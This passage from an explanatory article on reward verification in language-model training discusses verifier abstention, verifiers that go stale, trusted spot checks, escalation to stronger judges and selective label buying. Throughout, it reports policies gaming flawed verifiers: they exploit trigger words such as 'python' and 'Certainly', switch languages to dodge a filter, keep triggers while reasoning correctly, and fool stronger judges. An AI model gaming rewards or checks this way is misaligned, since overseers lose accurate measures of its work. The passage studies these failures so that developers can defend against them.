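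Another experiment gives some support for partial abstention. When the "python" flaw worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the flaw, and training was close to normal. A verifier that withheld half of these false approvals and counted them as 0 would produce the same rewards as in the 50% case. But the flaw failed at random, whereas a real verifier's abstentions would depend on the answer, so the policy might find a version of the trick on which the verifier rarely abstains.

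False approvals of familiar-looking arguments would remain. A near miss in arithmetic is a good stand-in for such an argument, because it can have the same form as a right answer and differ only in the result. In the experiments, Qwen3 lost 16 points to such errors and OLMo3 lost 39.

In one experiment, the verifier rejected all English answers but still approved wrong answers in other languages if they contained the word "Certainly". Qwen3 switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the English trigger, so its training was only delayed. OLMo3's training collapsed. By analogy, abstaining on one class of arguments could move a policy towards or away from a remaining flaw in the verifier, and the developer may not be able to predict which.

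### Verifiers that fall out of date

Training also changes the kind of errors a policy makes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model made at least one error, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the difference. Part of the drop may be because the verifier and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend.

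Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Stronger models are more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, which produces a coherent solution with a wrong answer.

A verifier's overall accuracy can hide this decline. Suppose it approves 95% of right answers throughout. At the start of training, 40% of the policy's answers are right and the verifier catches 68% of the wrong ones. At the end, 80% are right and it catches 17%. Its accuracy is

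start: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 68% = 78.8%,

end: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 17% = 79.4%.

Accuracy has hardly changed, but J, the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong answers, has fallen from 0.63 to 0.12. The verifier still approves most right answers, but it now approves wrong ones almost as often.

Zhou and colleagues compared fixed models, so it is an inference that a single policy would change in the same way during training. Gupta and Joshi review studies that provide some direct evidence for other kinds of verifier. In one study, the policy's own majority vote served as the answer key, and reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. In another, a weak judge checked medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

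An abstaining verifier's threshold can go out of date in the same way, because the verifier may become more confident in the policy's wrong answers as they become more coherent. Retraining the verifier on new errors helps for a while. According to Gupta and Joshi, one team fine-tuned a judge on strings of text known to fool it. This cut the average number of false approvals per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false approvals had caused. Another search then found new strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

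### Regular checks by a trusted verifier

A developer can also use a more reliable verifier for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues tested this by using their error-free program on some steps and the flawed verifier on the rest. Where the flawed verifier alone made training plateau, using the error-free program on every tenth step reduced the plateau to a delay. Once the flawed verifier approves everything, it gives no gradient, so the policy learns only from the accurate steps. With the "python" flaw, using the error-free program on every tenth step slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required using the program on every second step.

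In most of these runs, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. The policy could therefore still exploit the flaw, and training might deteriorate again if the checks stopped.

A program can check arithmetic with very little compute, but a person may have to check proofs written in ordinary prose. A run of 500 steps with 256 answers per step produces 128,000 answers. Checking every tenth step means grading 12,800 of them, which at ten minutes per proof takes about 2,100 hours, or roughly one year of full-time work. Checking every second step means grading 64,000, which takes about 10,700 hours, or roughly five years.

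### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Consulting a stronger model only when the verifier is uncertain takes less compute. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The model also outputs an uncertainty that grows with the pair's distance from the training data, much like that of the Bayesian last layer. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, judges the pair instead. As a control, the researchers sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

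RM-Bench contains about 12,000 comparisons designed to mislead models that judge by style. Accuracy on it was 68.0% without the judge and 88.1% when the judge decided every pair.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The judge takes longer on difficult pairs, so in the last row, choosing by uncertainty took 15% more time than choosing at random for the same number of calls. It was still the better use of time. On an easier benchmark, it reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random choice took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

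The benefit to a trained policy was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained policies on about 20,000 prompts and measured their win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The policy trained without the judge won 28.1% of comparisons. Sending about 18% of pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8% when the pairs were chosen for uncertainty and 28.5% when they were chosen at random. A policy trained with fewer random calls to the judge won 26.5%, less than with no calls, so differences of a point or two may be partly chance.

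The number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the group. Four answers form 6 pairs and 16 answers form 120, so sending 18% of pairs to the judge takes about one call per prompt with four answers and about 22 with 16.

The model was confident in some of its errors, so they never reached the judge. On the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, the model was right only 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Sending the most uncertain 44% of all pairs to the judge raised this to 65.3%, but the judge would have reached 78.9% if it had seen every pair. Choosing pairs at random is less efficient but can uncover confident errors, so a developer might reserve some judge calls for randomly chosen pairs.

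### Choosing which labels to buy

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a case where uncertainty poorly indicated which answers needed checking. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics without an answer key, treating the most common answer to each problem as correct. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed because wrong majority answers earned reward and became more common.

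Training remained stable when the researchers left out the problems on which the majority was wrong. This is close to a test of ideal abstention, in which the verifier declines to judge exactly when it would be wrong. The result doesn't show what a real verifier would achieve, because the researchers needed the answer key to identify those problems.

They then bought the true answers to 20% of the problems and kept the majority answers for the rest. Choosing the problems at random didn't prevent the collapse. Nor did choosing those with the most varied answers, or choosing them by the probability the model gave its answers. Collapse was largely avoided only when they chose the problems where the true answer would change the update most. They measured this change as

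gap = √( Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)² ),

where Aᵢ is an answer's advantage under the true label and Ãᵢ its advantage under the majority label. For groups of eight, the formula gives:

| Group | Gap |
|---|---|
| Seven share a wrong answer, one is right | 5.66 |
| Five share a wrong answer, two are right, one is wrong in another way | 5.28 |
| Five share a wrong answer, three are wrong in other ways | 2.83 |
| The majority is right | 0 |

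Of the three groups with a wrong majority, the first would benefit most from a true label, because the majority label reverses every advantage. But it also shows the least disagreement, so a method that looks for disagreement would give it the lowest priority. A verifier that abstains when an ensemble disagrees has the same weakness, since ensemble members that make the same error will agree.

Computing the gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues also built a practical method, CARE. Two small classifiers, trained on the labels bought so far, predict which majority labels are reliable and how large the gap is for the others. CARE keeps the most reliable majority labels, buys labels where the predicted gap is largest, and drops the remaining problems from the update. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

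| Labels | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Part of CARE's advantage comes from dropping doubtful problems. Random selection, the two uncertainty-based methods and selection by the true gap all did better when the researchers trained only on the labelled problems, instead of also using unreliable rewards for the rest.

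### When the stronger judge is fooled too

Sending cases to a stronger judge helps only if the judge gets them right, and its advantage over a weaker verifier may shrink as the policy improves. Zhou and colleagues compared how well GPT-4o and a seven-billion-parameter model filtered out wrong solutions. GPT-4o was clearly more useful with weak and medium generators, but with strong ones, neither verifier helped much and the difference between them was small.

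Zhang found a similar pattern with newer judges. DeepSeek-V4-Pro separated correct programs from incorrect ones that had passed the tests with an AUROC of 0.894 when a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written them. On programs DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written itself, its AUROC was 0.617. A second judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did about as badly on DeepSeek's programs, so the low score seems to be due more to the programs being hard to judge than to a judge's bias towards its own work. The two sets covered different programs, and the study included only these two newer judges.

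A policy can also learn to fool a judge it never trained against. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained with reasoning models as judges wrote answers that also fooled the stronger judge that was supposed to measure true quality. The policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

In that situation, asking the stronger judge can be worse than giving no reward. In the earlier example, the verifier approved 20% of the uses of a trick and abstained on the other 80%. When abstentions counted as 0, the trick's average reward was 0.10 below the overall average, so training suppressed it. Suppose the abstentions instead go to a judge that handles everything correctly except the trick, which it approves 60% of the time. The policy's other answers are then approved 48% of the time, but the trick is approved 20% + 80% × 60% = 68% of the time, so training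 reinforces it. Training would suppress the trick only if the judge approved it less than 35% of the time.
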